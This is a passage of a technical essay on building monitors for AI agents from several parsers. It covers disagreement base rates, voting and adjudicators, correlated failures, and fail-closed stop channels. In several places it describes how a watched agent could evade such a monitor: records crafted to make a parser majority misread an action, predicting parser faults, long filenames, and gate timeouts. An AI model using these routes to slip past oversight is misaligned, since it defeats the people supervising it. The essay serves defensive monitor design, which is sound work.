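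Detecting more of the hostile records hardly changes the probability that a disagreement is hostile. If the parsers disagreed on all hostile records instead of 90%, the probability at a benign rate of 0.01% would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting the benign rate to a tenth of that, for example with a stricter format, would raise it to 8%. A disagreement would be as likely to be hostile as harmless at a benign rate of about 0.9 per million.

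By the same arithmetic, the rule from the SafeDocs exercise would not keep its 92% precision in a monitor. If one record in a million were bad and the rule still flagged 97% of bad records and 18% of good ones, its precision would be about 0.0005%.

A disagreement is still informative at a benign rate of 0.01%. The odds that a given record is hostile start at about one to a million, and a disagreement multiplies them by q/b = 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000. The probability that the record is hostile is still under 1% only because the starting odds were so low. That may justify storing the record or examining it with another program, but it is weak evidence for accusing the agent of anything.

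### Learning which patterns matter

If two parsers have disagreed about the format of a date in thousands of harmless records, another such disagreement means little, but a pattern of disagreement not seen in routine work deserves attention. *Looking for Non-Compliant Documents Using Error Messages from Multiple Parsers* (Robinson, 2021) presents a statistical test that makes this distinction without inspecting a file's contents.

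The test needs one sample of mostly valid files and another with a much higher proportion of invalid files. Robinson used 9,000 PDF files from the internet, 80% of them valid, and 1,000 files from a set labeled "dangerous", about half of them valid. He ran many parsers on them and recorded which of 955 error messages each file produced.

For each message k, let pₖ be the share of internet files that produced it. Let fₖ be 1 if a particular file f produced the message and 0 if it didn't. If the messages were independent, the probability of getting f's exact pattern of messages from an internet file would be the product over all 955 messages:

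`L_internet(f) = ∏ₖ [pₖ × fₖ + (1 − pₖ) × (1 − fₖ)]`

Each factor is pₖ if the message occurred and 1 − pₖ if it didn't. Robinson calculated L_dangerous(f) in the same way from the shares in the dangerous sample and took the ratio:

`λ(f) = L_dangerous(f) / L_internet(f)`

A high ratio means the file's messages are more typical of the dangerous sample. The test flags an internet file if its ratio exceeds a threshold, which the user sets according to how many false alarms they can accept.

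Suppose there are only two possible messages. A common warning occurs in 40% of internet files and 50% of dangerous ones, and a rare error occurs in 0.1% of internet files and 5% of dangerous ones. A file that produces only the warning gets a ratio of (0.50 × 0.95)/(0.40 × 0.999), or about 1.2, so the warning barely helps distinguish dangerous files from internet files. A file that produces only the error gets (0.50 × 0.05)/(0.60 × 0.001), or about 42, which makes it much more suspicious than the first file even though each produced one message.

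Messages are not independent, since several parsers may report the same fault. Robinson therefore calls the products pseudo-likelihoods and uses them only to classify files, not as true probabilities. He checked the results against manual judgements of each file's validity. For finding invalid files in the internet sample, the area under the curve was 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen invalid file would get a higher ratio than a randomly chosen valid one about 95% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. For finding valid files in the dangerous sample, using the inverse ratio, the area was 0.80.

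A monitor could apply the same calculation to patterns of disagreement, using routine records as one sample and records from a team of testers as the other. The result could then be combined with the base rates above. If a pattern were 100 times as common among hostile disagreements as among harmless ones, then at a benign rate of 0.01%, seeing that pattern would raise the probability that the record is hostile from 0.9% to about 47%.

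But the test reacts too strongly to new messages. If a message never occurred in the ordinary sample, its pₖ is zero, so a single occurrence makes L_internet(f) zero and the ratio infinite. This happened with some of Robinson's dangerous files, and those files were invalid. In a monitor, an update to the logging software could make the ratio infinite for thousands of harmless records. The designer can prevent this by giving every message a small minimum probability.

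A larger study shows how much harmless variation such a test has to handle. In *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex*, Robinson, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 13 parsers in a total of 29 configurations on 100,001 good PDF files and the same number of bad ones, and recorded 3,022 messages. The parser qpdf reported an error on 60% of the bad files, but also on 30% of the good ones. One of caradoc's warnings, about an extra line break after compressed data, appeared in 35% of the good files and only 3% of the bad ones. Counting messages would treat this warning as evidence of a bad file, and the researchers found that counting did much worse than comparing whole patterns of messages.

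Even whole patterns could be ambiguous. The most common pattern among the bad files occurred in 16,980 of them but also in 5,170 good files, so it multiplies the odds that a file is bad by only about 3.3. This is useful when half the files are bad, as in the study, but if one in a million is bad, the odds rise only to about three in a million.

Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that the starting probability is the hardest part of the calculation to estimate. They suggest treating it as a "risk factor", which the user sets higher if missing a dangerous file matters more and lower if false alarms do. This is sensible, but the test's output then partly reflects a policy choice and shouldn't be read as a measured probability of hostility.

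### Records that an adversary chooses

A benign rate is an average over the records that agents happen to send in ordinary use. For a given set of parsers, let s(x) be 1 if they disagree on record x and 0 if they agree, and let P(x) be the share of harmless records that are identical to x. The benign rate is then:

`b = Σₓ P(x) × s(x)`

An adversary can ignore P(x). It can look for any record with the s(x) it wants and send that record as often as it likes, even if no harmless agent would ever send it.

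Two JSON parsers may differ only in which value they keep when a name is repeated. If the logging software never repeats a name, the parsers could agree on 100 million ordinary records, and the designer would measure a benign disagreement rate of zero. An agent that can insert a repeated name into a record would still cause a disagreement every time it tried.

The results of the PDF studies depend heavily on who chose the files. The 120 files in the SafeDocs exercise were not a sample of normal use, since the testers had designed most of them to break the rules. Ambrose and colleagues found that most of the parsers accepted a much smaller share of these files than of those in Govdocs1. Poppler's acceptance rate fell from 95% on Govdocs1 to 36% on the SafeDocs files, pdfminer's from 99% to 65%, and pdftools' from 99% to 73%. Robinson likewise concluded that statistics alone would probably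 be insufficient for people who routinely handle files that test the limits of a format, and that they would need an analysis that takes the format's rules into account.

The contrast may be even sharper for JSON. The Register's *Run a JSON file through multiple parsers and you'll get different results* (2016), an article about the seriot.ch tests, concluded that no two parsers are quite alike. Those tests used edge cases and malicious inputs, so parsers could still agree almost perfectly on the short, regular records that logging software writes. A designer can therefore use a low disagreement rate on harmless input to estimate false alarms, but not to estimate how many disagreements an adversary could find.

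The adversary can also look for a record that every parser misreads in the same way. For that attack, the 90% assumed in the calculation above drops to zero, however low the benign rate is. Testers can't get the real overall figure from routine records, which contain few or no attacks. They can estimate it with hostile records of their own, but only for the kinds of attack they thought of.

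## Trusting the majority

A majority vote settles a disagreement without stopping the agent or calling anyone, which is attractive when the parsers disagree on 300 harmless records a day. The case for voting rests on three assumptions:

- Each parser rarely misreads a record.
- The parsers' errors are independent, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.
- Parsers that misread the same record seldom return the same wrong reading.

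Engineers borrowed voting from hardware, where copies of a component wear out at different times. A software flaw, however, is there from the start and affects every record that triggers it. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, the report on a NASA experiment, therefore cautions that the success of redundant hardware doesn't carry over directly to software.

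### The arithmetic of a vote

Let p be the probability that a parser misreads a record, and suppose that three parsers err independently. Exactly two of them err with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three err with probability p³. The probability that at least two are wrong is the sum:

`3p² − 2p³`

*N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of course notes, uses the same expression for the probability that at least two of three machines work, where p is the probability that each one works. The notes then multiply that probability by the voter's reliability. The formula above omits this factor, so it holds only if the voter is perfect.

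If three parsers each misread 1% of records, and their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 0.0298% of records, so voting makes errors about 34 times rarer. The benefit shrinks as the error rate rises and disappears at 50%, where the vote is wrong as often as a single parser. At 60%, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

The formula counts the vote as failed whenever two parsers err. This overstates the failure rate if the two can return different wrong readings, which leave no majority, but it is exact if the only possible results are "accept" and "reject".

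Independence matters more than either of the other assumptions. Suppose the three parsers share a tenth of their errors, perhaps because their programmers misunderstood the same sentence in the specification. They then all misread the same 0.1% of records. On the remaining records, each errs independently about 0.9% of the time, so at least two err together on another 0.024%. The total is about 0.12%, four times the rate with fully independent errors. Adding two more parsers with the same shared errors would lower it only to 0.101%.

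If all the parsers share an error that produces the same wrong reading, no adjudicator can detect it, because the readings match just as they do when every parser is correct. Only other evidence, such as another record of the same event, could reveal the mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption of independence in 1986. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program took radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor, returning 241 true-or-false results along the way. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove shared faults. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the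 results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed.

The researchers calculated how many joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently. From each program's failure rate pᵢ, they computed the probability that none fails, P₀ = ∏(1 − pᵢ), and the probability that exactly one fails, P₁. The probability that at least two fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, that gives about 126 joint failures, a tenth of the number observed. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

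About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero but not 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had debugged. Separate training didn't help either, since the common faults they had analyzed all involved programs from both universities. A monitor's designer therefore can't rely on a clear specification and separate teams to prevent shared errors.

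The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom process. They thought the problem was too small, the programs had not been tested enough, and a more disciplined method would have removed most of the faults.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, far below the 0.27 in the only experiment at the critics' university that reported a rate. The critics had based their case for independence on counts of identical faults in the code. But a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson had found that quite different faults can cause that. The NASA experiment, whose 20 programs were developed with a method close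 to the critics' own, also rejected independence. The critics had no comparable test of whether failures were independent.

One of their objections matters more for a monitor. Mark Joseph argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs that fail together return similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that returns nothing has also failed, since otherwise any program could become perfectly reliable by always aborting. Their reply is right for a flight controller, which has to keep flying the aircraft, but a monitor's adjudicator has other responses available, so a split vote is much better for it than a false majority.

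Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.00004 for groups of three programs, about 17 times lower than for single programs. Based on the individual failure counts, the rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently, more than 600 times lower than for single programs. A designer who assumed independence would have been right to add the programs but would have greatly overestimated how much they improved safety.

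### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Cost used to limit such designs, because N programs cost around N times as much as one. The Shape of Code notes that language models have changed this and people have begun experimenting with many versions again. A monitor's designer could now ask several coding agents for parsers and have a dozen within a day.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment by giving the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language (Pascal, Python or Rust). Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 screening tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

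Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, never failed. But on 429 inputs, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Using a different programming language often made no difference. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can contain them if they form an obtuse triangle. A less common fault came from the specification, which is ambiguous between two ways of measuring an angle that give different answers close to a threshold.

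Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. The researchers call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages make the benefit of voting look larger than it would be for most programs. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures, while the other 47 failed about 173 times on average. A vote is very good at removing the errors of one bad program, because the other two outvote it, but much worse at removing a fault that programs share.

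The published totals fit a simple explanation, in which 18 of the 48 programs share a fault that appears on 419 inputs. A group of three fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, and the number of such groups is:

`(18 × 17 / 2) × 30 + (18 × 17 × 16 / 6) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406`

If each of these groups failed 419 times and the others never failed, the mean would be 131.0, almost exactly the reported figure. On this reading, the fault affected 37.5% of single programs and 31% of groups, so voting made it only slightly less common.

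### Which kinds of diversity help

If separate programs share faults, the designer needs to know which differences between the programs reduce the sharing. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of varying the model, the programming language and the prompt. They collected solutions to 224 programming-contest problems from twelve models in five languages. They used one prompt to request code directly, another to request step-by-step reasoning and a third to request an unconventional solution.

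They measured how much of the possible benefit a vote delivered. For each group of programs, they calculated how reliable the vote would be if failures were independent, and subtracted the programs' average reliability. This difference is the most voting could gain. They then divided the actual gain by this maximum, so a score of 1 means voting did as well as it would have if failures were independent.

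| What the three programs could share | Score if they shared it | Score if they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. Asking for an unusual solution hardly helped, which is evidence against the easiest approach, asking one model for three parsers in three different ways. Even the more varied groups got less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five.

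Programs that looked different could also have the same weakness. In one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, which might have led a designer to conclude that they were diverse. But most of them made the same mistake of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's values were arranged.

No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. The best pair reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise measuring the best single model before paying for several. This finding is a reason for a monitor to doubt the majority's reading, but not to remove the other parsers, because a single parser gives no warning when it is wrong.

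The study used contest problems rather than parsers and didn't include the largest models. The researchers consider these problems a best case for independence because they have precise specifications with one correct result. Parsers for data formats with ambiguous rules could well share more errors.

### Why separate teams are not enough

Programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Ron and colleagues trace this argument to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that independent development doesn't guarantee independent failure.

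Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written parser misreads record x. If two teams work separately, the probability that both parsers misread x is θ(x)². The average over all records is:

`average of θ² = p² + variance of θ`

Here p is the overall error rate, the average of θ. The joint error rate equals p² if the variance is zero, meaning that every record is equally hard, and is higher than p² otherwise.

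Imagine that 2% of records repeat a field name, that half of all programmers handle these wrongly, and that nobody misreads anything else. Each parser then has an error rate of 1%. If their errors were independent, two parsers would both be wrong on 0.01% of records, but they are both wrong on 0.5%, 50 times as many. With three parsers, at least two are wrong on half of the records that repeat a field name, or 1% of all records. A majority vote is therefore no more accurate than one parser, even though the teams worked in isolation.

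So the overall error rate can be low even when the first assumption fails badly on the records that matter. A designer should measure error rates separately for repeated names, long numbers, deep nesting and other difficult features.

### Rules that need k of N votes

A majority vote among three parsers is a k-out-of-N rule, which acts when at least k of N parsers give a particular result. The rule that flagged PDF files when two of four parsers rejected them was another. A monitor with three parsers could raise an alarm when at least one, at least two or all three reject a record.

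A low k catches more bad records, and a high k causes fewer false alarms. Assume that each of three parsers rejects 90% of hostile records and 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

| Parsers that must reject | Hostile records missed | Harmless records flagged | False alarms per million harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.1% | 2.97% | 29,701 |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 0.03% | 298 |
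| 3 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.0001% | 1 |

Shared errors weaken these effects. If the parsers all reject the same harmless records, requiring a second rejection removes no false alarms. If they all accept the same hostile records, raising an alarm on any single rejection catches no more of them than one parser would.

*Redundancy in Decision-Making Systems* shows how to choose the number of votes that makes a wrong decision least likely, with target detection as one application. Minimizing errors is the wrong goal for a monitor if hostile records are very rare. With one hostile record in a million, requiring all three parsers to reject a record causes about 1.3 errors per million records, while requiring two causes about 298. Requiring all three therefore minimizes errors, but it misses more than a quarter of the hostile records.

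A monitor has to weigh missed hostile records and false alarms differently. On these figures, requiring two rejections instead of three is worthwhile only if a missed hostile record does at least as much harm as about 1,200 false alarms. Letting one rejection trigger the alarm is worthwhile only if that ratio is above about 1.1 million. The lower thresholds can make sense if a false alarm takes a few seconds of computing time, but less so if each alarm stops an agent.

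*An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi et al., 2009) tested the engines of 32 antivirus products on 1,599 malware samples that decoy machines had collected over 178 days. Pairs of products that flagged a file when either one recognized it detected substantially more samples than single products did. But all the samples came from attacks, so the study measured how much a low k improves detection, not how many false alarms it causes. Those false alarms could arise on nearly all the input to an AI monitor, because nearly all of it is harmless. The same is true of an intrusion-detection system, which inspects network traffic for attacks.

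### Consensus and weighted votes

With more than three parsers, the largest group that agrees may not be a majority. McAllister and colleagues propose consensus voting, in which the adjudicator takes the result with the most votes even if fewer than half of the programs returned it. If eleven parsers split five, four and two, consensus voting adopts the reading with five votes, while a majority vote would need six.

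If failures are independent and all wrong results are equally likely, adding programs provably helps when each program is right with a probability above 1/r, where r is the number of possible results. With four possible results, even programs that are right only 30% of the time would help, because their wrong answers are spread across the other three results. In one simulated example with four possible results and five programs, whose reliabilities averaged 0.623, a majority vote was right 73.5% of the time, less often than the best single program (81.9%). Consensus voting was right 85.1% of the time.

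When two results tie for first place, consensus voting picks one at random. McAllister and colleagues justify the random choice for systems in which a wrong answer does no more harm than no answer. In a monitor, a wrong answer usually does more harm, because a false reading can hide an attack while a missing one at least prompts a question. The monitor's adjudicator should therefore treat a tie as unresolved.

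Consensus voting gives every parser the same weight, although some are more reliable than others. *Optimal Design of Systems Subject to Two Types of Error*, which covers relay circuits and juries, works out the conditions under which a k-out-of-n rule is optimal. When those conditions don't hold, the adjudicator can do better by considering which parser gave which reading.

*A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, by Kim, Vouk and McAllister, uses each program's record of past errors to choose a result. There are r possible results, and program i is right with probability pᵢ. Each result's score is the product of one factor per program: pᵢ if the program returned that result, and (1 − pᵢ)/(r − 1) if it returned another. The adjudicator adopts the result with the highest score.

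For example, suppose that parser A is right 99.9% of the time, and that B and C are each right 90% of the time. A returns "payroll", while B and C return "public". If these are the only two possible values, the scores are:

- "payroll": 0.999 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00999
- "public": 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00081

The odds favor the single reliable parser by about 12 to 1. But if there are 101 possible folders, each parser's chance of error is spread over 100 wrong values. The scores become about 0.000001 for "payroll" and 0.000008 for "public", so the odds favor the majority by about 8 to 1. This holds only if B and C don't share a typical mistake. If both keep the last of two repeated values, for example, the adjudicator should use something closer to the first calculation.

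Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20 programs from the NASA experiment, using versions from before final testing so that many correlated faults remained. They estimated each program's reliability from 500 inputs and had groups of programs vote on 500 other inputs. Weighting usually beat both majority and consensus voting, especially when the programs differed greatly in quality. But in one group of five, a majority vote was right on 486 inputs and the weighted vote on 481, and in a group of three, consensus voting was right on 482 and the weighted vote on 468.

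### The optimal adjudicator

Weights still treat each parser separately, so they can't capture other things the designer might know, such as that B and C use the same library and often fail together. *Adjudicators for diverse-redundant software* (Di Giandomenico, 1989) defines the optimal adjudicator as the one most likely to produce a correct result given the information available to it. Di Giandomenico and Strigini proved that such an adjudicator exists. No adjudicator with the same information can do better, so a designer can use it to judge whether a simpler rule is good enough.

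A table of joint error probabilities shows how it works. The figures here are invented, and for simplicity any parsers that err on the same record return the same wrong reading:

| Parsers that misread the record | Records per million |
|---|---|
| None | 998,773 |
| A only | 20 |
| B only | 500 |
| C only | 500 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 200 |
| All three | 5 |

When B and C agree and A returns something else, either A alone is wrong, which happens on 20 records per million, or B and C are both wrong, which happens on 200. The probability that A is right is 200/220, or 91%, so the optimal adjudicator chooses A's output over the majority's. If B or C is the parser that differs, the odds are 500 to 1 in favor of the majority, so the adjudicator uses the majority's output.

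A majority vote would be wrong on 207 records per million and the optimal adjudicator on 27; both totals include the five unanimous errors. Weighting each parser by its individual reliability wouldn't find the better answer. A is wrong on 27 records per million, and B and C on 706 each, but if there are two possible readings and errors are assumed to be independent, the weighted scores would still favor B and C over A by about 54 to 1.

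The adjudicator can also withhold a reading. Chiaradonna also covers components with a fail-safe mode, where the system can withhold its result. When A dissents in this example, the best available reading is still wrong one time in eleven. Withholding it is better if a false reading does more than eleven times as much harm as a withheld one.

Filling in such a table is the hard part, because the designer needs many records whose true contents are known, and the most important entries cover the rarest cases. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to take it as given. Showing with 95% confidence that three parsers err together on fewer than one record in a billion would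 take about three billion independent records without a joint error. Collecting them at a million a day would take more than eight years, and someone would have to know the correct reading of every record.

A designer can still use rough knowledge of how the parsers are related. If two parsers share a library, counting them as one vote is probably closer to optimal than counting them as two.

### Two majorities that were wrong

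On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, in southern France, during a test flight at the end of a lease, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors to measure the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its computers used this angle to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly and stalling.

The French investigation agency BEA found that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water a few days before the accident without following the procedure for protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during the flight, so both stuck at nearly the same value. The computers rejected the third sensor, which still worked, because its readings differed from the other two. The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate the stall protection, which could no longer activate. The BEA also blamed the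 decision to improvise this demonstration at that altitude, so the false majority was only part of the cause.

The sensors were identical, and one rinse damaged two of them. Those two agreed because of the shared damage, not because of the air outside. A calculation that assumed independent errors would have made this outcome look almost impossible.

The other case involved separately written software. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain by agreeing on each new block of transactions. Different computers run different programs, partly so that a bug in one program won't corrupt the ledger. On 24 February 2025, developers activated an upgrade called Pectra on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. Three widely used programs, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for the contract that receives deposits on that network. They accepted a block that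 was invalid under the correct settings, while Erigon and Reth rejected it.

Most of the network followed the invalid block. Computers that had voted for it couldn't simply switch their votes, because Ethereum penalizes contradictory votes. The network didn't resume normal finalization, the process that makes blocks permanent, until 10 March. No real money was at stake, because this was a test network.

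The three programs had different developers and were written in different languages, but they all had the same wrong setting. A monitor's parsers could fail in the same way if they all read field names or format versions from one file. Recovery took so long partly because earlier votes were hard to withdraw, which shows the danger of making a vote binding.

### Records chosen to fool the majority

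Average error rates give little protection against an adversary, which can choose records that most of the parsers misread.

The shared fault in the coding-agent experiment affected 419 of a million random inputs, or about 0.04%. That is a small problem in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows about the fault could use one of those inputs in every attack, and about 31% of the groups of three would return the wrong result each time. The groups that never failed aren't necessarily safe either, since an attacker could search for failures among inputs that the million random tests didn't include.

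Difficult inputs also tend to produce more shared errors. Nogueira and colleagues separately analyzed edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain, and on edge cases 71.8% did. The average excess of joint failures rose from 2.04 to 3.39 standard deviations. An adversary looking for a false majority would start with such inputs.

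If a coding agent wrote the parsers, the watched AI system might also be able to predict their mistakes by writing a few parsers of its own. This would be easiest if it used the same model as the coding agent, because programs from one model share more failures than programs from different models.

A simple majority vote is particularly weak against this kind of attack because it discards the dissenting reading, which may be the only sign of the attack. If an agent finds a record that parsers A and B misread in the same way and C reads correctly, the adjudicator adopts the false reading.

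That is a strong objection to treating the vote as final, but the adjudicator can still adopt the majority's reading provisionally while keeping the dissenting reading and the raw bytes. The monitor then applies its rules to both readings. If the majority says the agent is reading "notes.txt", the dissenter says "notes.TXT", and the agent is allowed to read both files, the monitor can continue with the majority's version and let a program examine the difference later. If the dissenter says the agent is writing to "payroll", the monitor shouldn't grant permission just because the vote was two to one.

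Keeping the minority parsers' output also lets the monitor correct its mistakes. A later record might show that the payroll file has changed, even though most parsers' output showed that the agent never touched it. The operators can then use the stored bytes to re-examine the disputed record, find out which parsers were wrong and check whether the same pattern occurs elsewhere. This works for decisions that the monitor can still reverse, but once an agent has sent a file outside the company, a corrected reading can only explain what happened.

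## Discarding the record or failing closed

A vote leaves some disagreements unsettled, such as a three-way split, or a lone dissenting reading in which the agent writes to the payroll folder. The adjudicator then has to act without knowing the correct reading of the record. Guards on protected networks routinely refuse doubtful files, but they do a different job from a monitor, so their practice doesn't show that discarding the record is the cautious choice.

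### Filters and monitors

An import filter decides which files from an untrusted system may enter a protected one. Smooks (2021), an open-source data processing project, describes a filter for NITF files, an image format that national security systems use. The filter unpacks each file, checks that it contains what it should, and repacks it before sending it on. If a file fails the check, the filter sets it aside for a person to examine. Under a similar rule from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), data that staff import by hand stays in quarantine if it fails a security check, until a reviewer approves or refuses its release. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires government agencies to block all executable files and active content from entering a classified domain.

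The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) based its pattern for safely importing data on "transform and verify". Software converts a complex file into a simpler format, which removes most of what an attacker could hide in the original's structure, and a separate component checks the simple version against strict rules. *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection*, by Glasswall, a company that sells such filters, describes doing the check on a programmable chip.

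The NCSC is retiring this pattern and will gradually replace it with new ones for moving data between areas of different trust, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. In *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), the NCSC tells designers to consider the whole flow of data and not to expect one appliance between two networks to eliminate the risk.

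American guidance for these filters, known as Raise the Bar, also calls for redundancy, the first item in its acronym RAIN (redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable). When two independent filters run in series, a file enters only if both pass it, so any disagreement keeps it out.

For a filter, discarding a disputed file is a way of failing closed. The protected network stays as it was, but someone goes without a file, which the sender can usually resend in another form.

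A monitor that discards a record usually fails open, because the activity the record describes happens whether or not the monitor can read the record. Suppose an agent writes to the payroll folder, and one parser reads the folder as "public", another reads it as "payroll", and the third rejects the record. If the monitor discards the record, the write still goes ahead, just as if the monitor had approved it, and the monitor no longer has any evidence of it.

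Discarding a record also makes later records harder to interpret correctly. If the discarded record showed the agent renaming "payroll.txt" to "notes.txt", a later record of the agent sending "notes.txt" to an outside address will look harmless in every parser's output.

### Gates and logs

Some monitors control the activity they watch. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a 2026 guide to protecting the computers that run industrial equipment, distinguishes intrusion detection systems, which passively watch traffic and alert operators, from intrusion prevention systems, which block or quarantine traffic in real time. Similarly, some AI monitors read a log afterwards, while others act as gates.

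With a gate, the effect of discarding depends on what happens when the gate receives no decision:

| Type of monitor | Result of discarding a disputed record |
|---|---|
| Gate that releases an action only on approval | The action does not run, but the monitor loses its evidence of the attempt |
| Gate that releases an action unless it receives an objection in time | The action runs unchecked |
| Monitor that reads a log afterwards | The action has already run, and the monitor loses its evidence of it |

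Discarding a record is safe for the action in question only if the gate blocks the action until it is approved. A single timeout setting can remove this protection. If agents spend too long waiting for slow checks, a designer might release any action that gets no answer within two seconds. The gate would then allow the action every time a disagreement took longer than that to settle.

A gate that handles the request itself, and not just a description of it, can also borrow the transforming step from import filters and build a new command from the reading its parsers agree on. The program that carries out the action receives only the new command, so it cannot interpret the agent's original bytes differently from the monitor. When the parsers disagree, the gate has no agreed reading to build from and should hold the action.

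Copying a filter's design also has a risk. The NCSC recommends data diodes, which are hardware one-way links, for bringing logs into an isolated monitoring system, but warns that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data. It does not count a diode as a cross-domain solution if software parsers on the trusted side then have to make the content safe. Because those parsers may have vulnerabilities, the NCSC expects hardware to verify at least the content's structure.

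A monitor could follow this advice by placing a chip in front of its parsers to enforce a maximum length, a permitted set of characters and a limit on nesting. In an import filter, the chip would drop whatever broke these rules. If the monitor's chip did the same, an agent could hide an action on a file by giving the file a very long name. For each record it holds back, the chip should pass on a short notice in a fixed format, with the record's number and length, and send the raw bytes to storage that no parser reads automatically.

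### Four meanings of "fail closed"

Since discarding rarely protects a monitor, the main alternative is to fail closed. People use this phrase for several responses, which differ greatly in cost:

- The monitor rejects one record, and the action it describes does not run.
- The monitor quarantines the record and raises an alarm.
- The monitor suspends the task that produced the record.
- The monitor suspends the whole AI system.

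Rejecting a single record works only at a gate. The agent sends its request over the one-way link, and the gate sends its decision to the program that would carry out the action. The agent will eventually notice that nothing happened, and it may try again or continue as if the action had succeeded, so the designer has to decide what the agent should do when it gets no result.

Quarantine needs no channel back to the watched system, because the storage and the alarm are both on the monitor's side of the link. It is enough for an import filter, since a quarantined file can wait for weeks without harming anyone. A monitor's quarantined record, however, may describe the first step of an activity that is still going on. Quarantining the record preserves the evidence but doesn't stop the activity, so the monitor fails open unless it also pauses the activity.

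To suspend one task, the monitor must identify which task sent the record. If the task's ID is inside the disputed bytes, the parsers may disagree about that too, or the agent may have written another task's ID. The logging software should therefore attach the ID outside the part of the record the agent can influence, for example in a fixed-length header.

Suspending the whole system requires the least information, because the monitor does not have to identify which agent was responsible, but it also interrupts every agent that did nothing wrong.

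### Stop channels

Because the one-way link carries nothing back, the monitor needs a separate channel to suspend the agents. The simplest kind carries a stop command, but it fails open, meaning the agents continue if a cable breaks or the monitor crashes before sending the command.

Permission that lapses unless the monitor renews it avoids this. Suppose each permission lasts ten seconds and the monitor renews it every three. When the parsers disagree, the monitor stops sending renewals, and the agent loses access within ten seconds. A broken cable or a crashed monitor has the same effect. Each renewal needs a number and an expiry time, so that nobody can record one and reuse it later.

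An agent can still do harm in the ten seconds before its permission expires, and the expiry cannot undo the action that caused the disagreement. Shorter permissions reduce the delay but make brief network faults more disruptive. Irreversible actions also need a check before they run.

Lapsing permission also makes the agents depend on the monitor. If the monitor is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the agents will be idle for about nine hours a year even if the parsers never disagree. A second monitor on separate hardware can take over the renewals if a machine breaks, but it won't help if both monitors run the same parsers and a record crashes them both.

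Giving a monitor any control conflicts with other advice in the NCSC guide, which says that monitoring and analysis systems should observe industrial equipment but not directly control it. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the monitor could control everything it watches. A stop channel that can only grant or withhold permission keeps most of the benefit of this separation. An attacker could stop the agents, or keep them running when they should stop, but could not send them new commands.

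The NCSC describes three strategies for isolating an industrial site that can also help a monitor's designer. Operators of a site with few internal controls have to cut every outside connection. If they have separated the site's services, they can disconnect only the affected one. If a data diode carries the site's telemetry, they may be able to keep that link running while they isolate the rest. This last strategy suits a stopped AI system because the monitor can keep receiving records that show whether the agents stopped. The NCSC also tells operators to test their isolation plans regularly and to identify connections whose loss would create unsafe conditions.

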